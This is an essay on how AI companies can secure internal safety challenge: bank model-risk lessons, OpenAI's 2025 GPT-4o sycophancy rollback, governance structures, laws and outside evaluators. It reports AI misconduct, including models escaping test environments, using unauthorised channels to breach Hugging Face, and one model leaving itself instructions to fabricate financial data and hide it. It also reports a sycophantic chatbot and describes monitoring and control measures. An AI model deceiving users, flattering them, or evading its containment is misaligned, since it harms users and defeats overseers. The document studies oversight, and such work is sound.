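These rules depend on where internal use begins, and words such as "extensively" and "large-scale" leave that open to interpretation. A model might spread from one research team to half the company within two weeks without anyone making a decision that looks like a deployment. JPMorgan's staff had agreed to start using their new risk model before its reviewers finished if the January tests looked all right. Microsoft exposed the public in India to GPT-4 and treated this as a test.

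A company could avoid much of this argument by starting the review when a model first gets access to something it could damage, such as the live internet, the company's own code or customers' data. An engineer has to grant each kind of access, so the company's systems could automatically notify safety staff and withhold access until they reply.

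## Why objections from people already harmed are weak

Safety staff need early access to a model because their job is to find a flaw before it hurts anyone. People already hurt by a flaw can object without that access because they have seen the damage, and they have a strong reason to complain. Their complaints are a challenge from affected parties, meaning objections from people harmed by an outcome rather than people whose job is to review it. In 2011, US bank supervisors explained why it would be a mistake for a company to employ fewer reviewers and rely on such complaints instead. Most of their argument also applies to AI releases.

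### The supervisors' warning about model users

The Federal Reserve and OCC welcomed criticism from the employees who use a bank's models, such as a lending manager who prices loans using a model's estimates of default risk. These employees know the business, and when they dispute an estimate, they can make the developers explain and justify their assumptions. But the agencies doubted that banks could rely on this criticism.

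Users may hardly object if a model barely affects their results, if they think a correction would hurt their business line, or if change seems expensive or difficult. For example, if correcting a loan-default model would mean retraining 300 loan officers, the lending manager may prefer to tolerate an error he knows about.

Users who object tend to examine only the parts of a model that most directly affect their measured performance or pay. The manager will check the model's estimates for the small businesses he lends to, but may never look at its estimates for a region where he has no customers.

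Users also rarely question errors in their favour. The manager complains when the model overstates his customers' risk and he loses loans to a rival bank, but he has little reason to complain when it understates the risk, because he makes more loans and earns a larger bonus. The agencies added that users may wrongly take favourable results as a sign that the model is sound. They told banks to weigh users' motives carefully and to seek criticism from people outside the business line as well.

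The agencies based this argument on incentives and offered no data for it. A bank can partly make up for each user's narrow attention by asking many different users, since somebody lends in every region. But asking more users does not help when an error benefits all of them. During a housing boom, for example, a model that underestimates the danger of falling house prices may benefit every mortgage lender in the bank.

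In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC dropped these warnings and kept only the value of users' input. In 2011, they expected questions particularly from managers who were significantly affected by an outcome and disagreed with it. Now they expect questions particularly when outcomes are "unexpected". The new description is of a fairer critic, since a manager who questioned every surprise would also question an unexpected profit, but the old description seems more realistic.

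The agencies still want challenge to come from people independent enough to stay objective, so they have not endorsed replacing reviewers with users. But a bank that reads only the current text will learn why it should consult users without learning why it should also be skeptical of them.

### How complaints distort the picture

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 50 hurt someone and 50 benefit someone. People object to 60% of the errors that hurt them and 5% of the errors that benefit them. The company fixes every error it hears about.

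| | Errors that hurt someone | Errors that benefit someone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Reported and fixed | 30 | 2.5 | 32.5 |
| Remaining | 20 | 47.5 | 67.5 |

About 92% of the errors the company hears about are ones that hurt someone. A manager who knew the model only through complaints would think it almost never erred in anyone's favour, although half of its errors were favourable. After the repairs, 70% of the remaining errors are favourable.

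The drop in complaints also makes the improvement look larger than it is. If people object at the same rates to the remaining errors, the company will receive about 14 complaints in the next round, down from 32.5. That is a 56% drop in complaints, although errors have fallen by less than a third.

Fixing only the reported errors can even make a model's overall results worse. Suppose each error moves a bank's profit forecast by $1 million, downwards if it hurts the user and upwards if it benefits them. At first the errors cancel out, but fixing the reported ones leaves the forecast $27.5 million too high, even though every fix was correct.

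A better complaints system does not necessarily solve this. If an easier form raised both reporting rates by half, to 90% and 7.5%, only about 51 errors would remain, but 90% of them would be favourable. The imbalance comes from the gap between the two rates, and an easier form gives people no more reason to report errors in their favour.

### Disasters that leave nobody to complain

Some flaws hurt nobody for years and then cause enormous damage. A flaw with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year has about a 90% chance of producing no victims and no complaints for ten years.

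A lack of complaints is therefore very weak evidence of safety. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has such a flaw. After ten years without a disaster, she should still put the chance at about 47%. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the flaw has an expected cost of $100 million a year, probably more than any problem people have complained about.

AI companies often replace a model within months, which makes the difficulty worse. A model on sale for six months has only about a 0.5% chance of causing this disaster, so the company will almost certainly retire it without incident and may train its successor the same way.

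### Inside users and outside victims

The lending manager works for the bank, so he can phone the model's developer, compare the estimates with his own loan records and complain to his boss. Many people harmed by an AI model are outside the company and can do none of this. A customer can click a thumbs-down button or write to the support team. Someone who has never used the product, such as the victim of a fraudster who did, may not know which company's model was involved.

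Outsiders also cannot see the company's test results or how often the same thing has happened to others. An executive can dismiss a complaint as a one-off, and the person complaining cannot prove otherwise. Outsiders usually object only after release, when a change costs the company most.

Some people do not realise that an AI model has harmed them. A loan applicant knows at once when a bank refuses the loan. But a man whose chatbot calls his poor business plan brilliant may thank it, and may blame the market when the business fails a year later.

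Product managers are probably an AI company's closest equivalent to a bank's model users. They know the product well, and their results improve when customers enjoy it and come back. If an error pleases customers, product managers have little reason to question it either.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

This happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, made it more sycophantic, or likely to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could affect mental health and make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

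During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

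A small change in weighting can reverse what a model learns. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the score, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. A model can become sycophantic this way without anyone at the company wanting it to.

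OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to different versions of a product. The users seemed to like it, based on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much they used the model. But OpenAI had partly trained the model on user approval, so measuring approval again was unlikely to reveal the problem.

Overall ratings can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 2% of users ask about stopping a prescribed medicine, and the new model wrongly encourages them. Many of them would probably be pleased with the answer. Even if all of them objected, the approval rate would fall by at most two percentage points, which a friendlier tone for everybody else could easily offset.

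### Why the testers' doubts did not stop the update

Experienced staff at OpenAI also talked to the updated model, a practice the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while and was researching related problems, but its launch process did not test for it.

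OpenAI had to decide whether these subjective doubts justified holding back an update with good test results. It released the update because users had reacted well, and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), who blogs about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to give automated tests and the A/B test more weight than the experts' judgment.

The decision looks worse in hindsight. A vague unease is weak evidence, and a company that delayed every update because of one would release very little. But the users' approval should not have eased the testers' concern, because users were indicating whether they enjoyed the model's answers, while the testers were judging whether it behaved as OpenAI thought it should.

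### How the public reversed the update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Public complaints had helped get the update reversed within days, although expert testers had been unable to stop it before launch.

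People a model has harmed have several advantages over safety staff. They know what it did to them, often in a situation no tester had considered. OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on how many people were turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, though those users knew they were using it that way. Harmed people also have no unvested shares or promotion at the company to lose. Their evidence is harder to dismiss, because an executive who gave a flaw a 5% chance of existing can't keep that estimate once the flaw has hurt people.

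Scale probably explains much of the difference between the A/B test and the public reaction. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one user in 10,000 complains, a test on 5,000 people will probably produce no complaints, while 500 million users will produce 50,000. People can also post a chatbot's answers online, and flattery is easier to notice when it is aimed at someone else.

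The complaints had an unusually good chance of succeeding because the flaw appeared in ordinary conversations within hours, a very large number of people could see it, and OpenAI still had the previous version ready to restore. Emotional dependence that develops over six months would produce slower and more scattered complaints. The complaints ended the release, but they could not help people who had already acted on bad advice.

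### What OpenAI promised in 2025

Before the update, the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact, but mostly used the results to track progress. After restoring the old version, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good and only testers' judgement pointed to a problem. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and announce even minor updates and their known limitations.

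The commitment to block a launch on testers' judgement matters most, because it gives testers influence they lacked in April 2025. It is unclear whether OpenAI will act on it, although one of its reasons for holding back GPT‑6.1 Astra was a behaviour problem of this kind, in how the model reported its work.

OpenAI also planned an "alpha" phase for some models, in which volunteers would try them and give feedback before release. This would let users object while the model is still easy to change. But people who volunteer to test a chatbot may enjoy flattery as much as the A/B users did. OpenAI would learn more by asking them specific questions, such as whether the model had talked them into anything they later regretted.

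### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, the harmed party, knew about the problem before OpenAI's leaders understood it. Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July.

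OpenAI could have known much earlier. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent communicate through an unauthorised channel and gain forbidden internet access in late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure. On 5 July, other staff opened a security investigation into related activity, but the leaders responsible for it did not know how significant the agents' communication was. Tests then resumed, and the models broke into Hugging Face within days. Staff had noticed the warning signs in May, but the information did not reach people who could have acted on it.

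Hugging Face then had far more influence than most victims. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI executives and asked for full details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). A small business with no well-known chief executive would probably not have got that meeting. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that other AI executives also demanded details. OpenAI published a technical report a month later.

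### What OpenAI changed after the breach

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not run them on the tests that led to the breach. It now requires them for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol use tools. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

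This rule reverses the burden of proof that the GPT-4o testers faced. A serious alert that nobody can explain is now enough to interrupt a test, although the testers' unexplained doubts were not enough to delay a release. The rule may cause many unnecessary pauses, but pausing a test for an hour is usually much less disruptive than delaying a launch.

OpenAI also promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. These rules address the failure in May most directly, because better monitoring achieves little if the people who see a warning do not know whom to tell. In its August account, OpenAI did not say who would be able to stop a run, or whether they would include ordinary safety researchers.

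OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the monitors should have done well on a breach that OpenAI had learned from when improving its monitoring.

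A new incident in September was a fairer test. A model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This time the company learned of the escape without a victim reporting it. The incident probably contributed to that month's pause in training, which lasted until 1 October, according to Infobae.

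The September model also did something similar to what the July models had done, and OpenAI had prepared for that. A company that learns from its victims will tend to look for the kind of harm they suffered, just as the bank users examine only what affects their own results. Monitors that look for unauthorised access will not necessarily detect a chatbot that makes people dependent on it.

### Disclosure without a victim

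For a time, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, which distributes software packages (The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*). OpenAI officials also knew that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki site in the spring, but chose not to disclose it. The site was dormant, so it probably had few users left to complain. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

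On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a framework for investigating and disclosing unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. The framework can cover incidents that caused no harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The company published six cases at the same time, the earliest from October 2025. In one, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user.

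In that case, the user would receive what looked like finished work and have no reason to complain until somebody relied on the invented figures. By looking for such cases itself, OpenAI can find some of the favourable errors that complaints miss. But it chooses which ones to publish, and it warned that the six cases do not indicate how often its models misbehave.

### Using complaints in independent review

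Complaints are most useful when someone else is also looking for errors. Suppose safety staff find 30% of the 100 errors in the earlier model, regardless of whom the errors benefit.

| Who looks for errors | Harmful errors found | Favourable errors found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people only | 30 | 2.5 | 32.5 |
| Safety staff only | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Both, working independently | 36 | 16.75 | 52.75 |

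The safety staff find slightly fewer errors overall than the affected people, but six times as many favourable errors. Together, the two groups find more than half of all errors. A company that judged its safety staff only by the number of errors they found might replace those staff with a complaints form and lose most of its ability to detect favourable errors.

Users and testers can also help each other. A user who reports one dangerous answer about medicine gives testers a reason to try 1,000 similar questions and find out whether the answer was a fluke. If the testers had recorded doubts about the model before launch, the complaint is some evidence that they were right, and executives may take their next warning more seriously.

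Safety staff can partly correct the bias in complaints by reviewing a random sample of conversations, including ones users liked, to estimate how often people report each kind of error. In the example, each complaint about a harmful error stands for about 1.7 such errors, and each complaint about a favourable error stands for 20. Multiplying the complaints by these weights gives the true number, 50 errors of each kind. The estimate for favourable errors would be rough because it relies on only two or three complaints.

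This correction does not work for a disaster that has not happened yet, because there are no complaints to multiply. Someone has to look for the flaw that could cause it and object before anyone is hurt.

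## Structures meant to secure challenge: separate lines, audit and outside evaluators

People whose job is to find flaws before they cause harm need a manager who does not run the product, and a way to take their concerns to someone else if that manager won't listen. Since 2022, researchers, lawmakers and AI companies have proposed structures to provide both. Each structure helps with only some of the conditions for effective challenge, and a company could adopt any of them without changing any release.

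### Three lines at an AI company

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would fill each line at an AI company. The first line would be research leads, product managers and the executives above them, who would answer for the risks of what they build. The second line would be a risk management team under a chief risk officer, along with legal and compliance staff. Internal audit would be the third line.

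Schuett doubted that existing safety teams should be put in the second line. He wrote that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could do the work, but that they rarely see risk management as their responsibility and companies should arguably not assign it to them. A researcher who designs a model's safeguards is building part of the product, so she would be reviewing her own work if she judged whether they were good enough. But a risk officer hired from a bank might be independent and still not understand the model.

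The scheme mainly improves incentives, because the reviewers' boss no longer depends on the launch. It does little to increase the reviewers' seniority. In Schuett's version, lawyers count as second line only if they have no power to decide, and the second line advises and challenges but does not block launches. A company could therefore adopt this structure, appoint a chief risk officer and have her comment on every launch without product leaders changing any of their decisions.

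Schuett listed several criticisms of the scheme from other industries. Second-line staff are often too close to the people making the profit, or lack the skill to challenge them. They may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Splitting responsibility for a risk among several groups can also leave no one responsible for it.

Schuett found no good study of whether the three lines reduce risk. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors, 75% said their organisation followed the scheme, but this is evidence only of its popularity. He suggested that companies should ask how to implement the scheme effectively, not whether it is effective. This is sensible advice for a manager, but it makes the scheme very hard to test, because its defenders can blame any failure on poor implementation.

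### Internal audit

Directors work part-time and learn about the company mostly from the executives they are supposed to supervise. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed giving them their own source of information. While a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate, for instance by pointing out flaws in the method behind it.

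Auditors at an AI company could check which dangerous capabilities the testers left out, and why. They could sit in on meetings about test results and object when researchers explain away a bad result. They could also check whether the company follows its safety framework in substance or only in form. Schuett wanted them to serve as a contact for whistleblowers too, because they are independent of management but still inside the company, so an employee could show them secret material without leaking it.

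Internal audit mostly improves access to the board, because bad news can reach it without going through the chief executive. Auditors can't stop a release themselves, and testers get no more time or computing power unless the board acts on what it hears.

Schuett conceded three limits. The first is that auditors take up senior people's time and may delay decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thought auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months. He considered such a delay good for society and possibly for the company, but an executive with a close competitor may disagree.

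Management can also capture the auditors, even when they formally report to the board, because executives often find informal ways to influence them. Schuett therefore wanted outside auditors as well. Audits also depend on the auditors' expertise, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. This shortage may be the hardest problem to fix quickly. An auditor who does not understand reinforcement learning can confirm that a test took place on the right date but cannot judge whether it was too easy.

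When he wrote, no leading AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function that checked how it managed AI risk. Large technology companies had internal auditors, but they mostly ignored the harm AI might do to society. More developers may now have to appoint auditors because some stock exchanges, including the New York Stock Exchange, require listed companies to have them. A newly listed AI company could meet that rule with a team that examines its accounts but not its models.

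### Separating the owner of a risk from its critic

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in a similar way but is stricter about who decides. Each risk has a "risk owner", a named senior manager who makes the decisions about it. A chief risk officer runs the process, advises and challenges, but must not own any risk. The researchers, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, feared that without such an officer, deadlines would take priority over safety.

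Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both approves deployment decisions and oversees the process, so the role does not fit this division. This gives the officer more power than Campos and colleagues would allow a chief risk officer. But someone who has approved a model has a reason to defend that approval when a tester later finds a problem.

The framework also relies on thresholds that the company sets in advance for danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and for protection, such as how well the company guards the model against theft. In a hypothetical example, a model that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If the company cannot reach the required protection, development must stop until it can.

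This could help a junior tester a great deal, because she would not have to persuade anyone that 60% is dangerous. Her company would have settled that months earlier. Campos and colleagues wanted most of this work finished before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to compromise. But they admitted that linking a test score to a probability of damage remains difficult. A company could also set its thresholds so high that no model reaches them, or change them once a model does.

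They also warned that managers at every level have reason to pass on good news and hold back bad news. If each of four levels passes on 70% of the bad news it receives, only 24% reaches the top. Separating owners from critics does not solve this unless the critics can hear directly from people near the bottom.

### What laws and public commitments require

By late 2026, one state law, one European code backed by a law, and two sets of voluntary promises were relevant to internal challenge at AI companies.

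| Text | Is it binding? | When did it take effect? | What had happened by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | No, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act | The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines in August 2026 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | 1 January 2026 | Developers had to have a reporting channel but did not have to publish how staff used it |
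| White House accord | No | Signed on 29 September 2026 | The first deadlines were still to come |
| Pledges to embed evaluators | No | Made in September 2026 | Anthropic had given one evaluator broad access, and OpenAI had signed narrower agreements with four |

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code, published in July 2025, covers "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. Companies that sign the chapter promise to assign responsibility for overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its owners, and giving assurance that the process is adequate.

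The code presumes that a company has done this if a board committee or another independent body oversees the risk, managers in charge of work such as research or product development own it, and someone such as a chief risk officer supports and monitors those managers without also running that work. Someone such as a head of internal audit must also be responsible for assurance. This division of roles closely resembles the three lines model. Companies also promise these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

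Another of the code's measures is for companies to promote a healthy risk culture. In the code's examples of such a culture, leaders communicate the safety framework clearly, staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk, and their incentives and independence encourage unbiased assessment. The examples also include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns, and the company acting on what they report, telling workers about its whistleblower policy every year, and not retaliating against those who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

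The code covers more of the conditions for effective challenge than the other texts, since it mentions incentives, independence, resources and a route to the board. But the cultural measures are only examples, and none of them requires an executive to accept an objection. A company could run the survey, appoint the officers and still launch on its original date. The experience of banks that had to appoint risk officers after the financial crisis suggests that a legal requirement to have such posts may achieve little by itself.

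### California's protection for safety staff

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting certain concerns, or use a contract or policy to stop them from doing so. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

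The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Under the law, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage, and that a model causes in one of a few specified ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

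Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such concerns. They must send the employee who reports a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least every quarter, but a report accusing one of them does not go to that person.

These rules make objecting less risky for employees and send some objections to the board. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Such a rule would matter in disputes like those at OpenAI, where the company and the former employee gave different reasons for the dismissal.

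The law would not cover many of the objections described earlier, though. Making a chatbot flatter its users is unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk. A developer must follow its own published framework, so a tester who reports that her company skipped a promised test is protected. If she thinks the promised test is too easy, she has to show a specific and substantial danger, and it may take a better test to reveal one. The list of protected recipients also leaves out independent evaluators such as METR, so this part of the law would not have covered the conversations for which two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs.

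A quarterly summary can also arrive too late, even if the company follows the law. If an employee reports a concern on 5 January and the model launches on 20 January, the directors might not learn of either until the end of March.

### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduced the accord's four layers of control. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not break into other systems. Each also promised to "empower an internal team" to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.

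The third layer is an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". An independent board committee receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. The signatories added that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

The law firm Baker Botts pointed out in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord also doesn't create a common auditor or a single method of testing.

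According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed with the administration on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January as well.

The accord would give safety findings a route to the board, which some companies lacked, but it gives no one the right to delay a release. The phrase "as intended" also leaves a large gap, because the company decides what it intends. If a company sets up a monitor to read 1% of an agent's actions and it does so, the control is operating as intended, even if 1% is far too little. A useful auditor would also have to ask whether the controls are strong enough, which the third layer does not require.

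### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. In October, Anthropic gave METR much broader access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described METR's terms, which can usefully be compared with OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception.

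| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Information | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Staff | Employees can share almost all information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
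| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's other agreements are narrower. Transluce, a research organisation, has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish findings, ITPro reported.

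Critics said this fell short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the evaluators and chooses which employees they may interview. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

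For internal safety staff, the limits on conversations matter most. An employee whose objection had no effect could tell an evaluator, who might investigate and publish. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often. An employee who is not on the approved list also has to accept that OpenAI will learn of the conversation. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, said former colleagues feared that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)).

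Embedded evaluators add competence and have no bonus that depends on a launch, but they may still depend on the company in other ways. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties of this kind. These ties also seem hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, those criteria state that evaluators should not own shares in the developer or receive funding from it.

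An evaluator that takes no money from a company still needs its permission to evaluate it again. If METR publishes a harsh report, Anthropic can decline to renew the arrangement, and no rule requires Anthropic to invite anyone equally critical. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a lopsided relationship in which outside evaluators negotiate with the companies they assess and have no uniform rules to protect them.

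Outside evaluators can be as short of time as they are of information. The outside team that investigated the breach of Hugging Face had six days on site in total. It had so much material to review that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

Evaluators have no formal power over a release, and a company could cooperate with them fully but publish their report a month after launch. The most important term of an evaluation agreement may therefore be whether the evaluators must report before the company decides, though this has received little attention.

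### A veto or a written override

None of the four texts in the table gives safety staff a veto over releases or requires executives to explain in writing why they overrode an objection. A company that wanted to go further would probably have to adopt one or both of these measures.

A veto lets a reviewer stop a release without persuading anyone, but it also gives the chief executive a much stronger reason to care who the reviewer is. The chief executive can appoint someone agreeable, or let it be known that the last person to block a launch soon left the job. If executives can override the reviewer and only have to explain why, they have less reason to avoid appointing a strict one, but they keep the power to release the model.

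Suppose a strict reviewer objects to 90% of seriously flawed releases and a compliant one to 20%. Suppose also that the chance of having a strict reviewer is 30% if the chief executive appoints a reviewer with a veto, and 80% in the other cases. These figures and the others below are invented.

| Arrangement | Flawed releases that draw an objection | Objections that succeed | Flawed releases stopped |
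|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, chief executive appoints | 41% | 100% | 41% |
| Written override, executives often refuse | 76% | 40% | 30% |
| Written override, executives usually give way | 76% | 60% | 46% |
| Veto, independent directors appoint | 76% | 100% | 76% |

With these figures, if executives give way to more than about 54% of objections, a duty to explain stops more flawed releases than a veto-holder chosen by the chief executive. The last row is far better than the others, and it differs from the first only in who appoints the veto-holder. A company that offers its safety chief a veto should therefore also say who can dismiss her.

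The table leaves out sound releases that a veto would delay. In an earlier example, staff objected to 18 of 90 sound releases and nine of the 10 flawed ones. If every objection were a veto, the company would delay all 27 launches. After wrongly delaying a few sound releases, a reviewer might stop using her veto even when she was right. Executives who could override her would let some of the sound releases through, if they could tell which ones were sound.

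An executive can satisfy a duty to explain an override by writing that he has considered the concerns carefully and believes the benefits outweigh the risks, then reusing that sentence for the next override. To prevent this, the company could require him to answer the specific evidence, say what result would have changed his mind, and sign his name. The board should receive his answer along with the reviewer's original objection in her own words.

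The board must also receive both documents before the release, with enough time to read them. If the documents arrive later, the directors may still use them to judge the executive, but they cannot stop a model whose weights are already public. A board might give proper attention to six overrides a year but not to 200, so the duty should cover only serious objections, and the reviewer should decide which of her objections are serious.

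Written overrides create evidence that a court or regulator may later demand. This is one of their main strengths, since an executive who has to sign his reasons may think harder before he rejects a warning. But it could also lead lawyers to advise staff to raise concerns by phone, or managers to press a reviewer to soften an objection before it becomes formal. The company would then have few overrides on file because staff had formally recorded few objections.

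For most releases, a duty to explain seems the better choice. Many flaws can be corrected after release, the reviewers will sometimes be wrong, and a company can introduce the duty without settling who makes the final decision on every product. The duty is too weak for a model that might cause a catastrophe or that the company cannot recall, because an explanation would not help the victims.

In those cases, the reviewer could have a temporary veto. Her objection would hold the release for, say, ten days, and the release could go ahead only if an independent board committee voted to allow it after hearing from her and the executive separately. A ten-day delay just before a rival's launch might be very expensive, so the company should define in advance which dangers justify a hold. The committee that the accord asks each company to create could take these votes, if its members understood AI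 well enough to disagree with the people who built the model.
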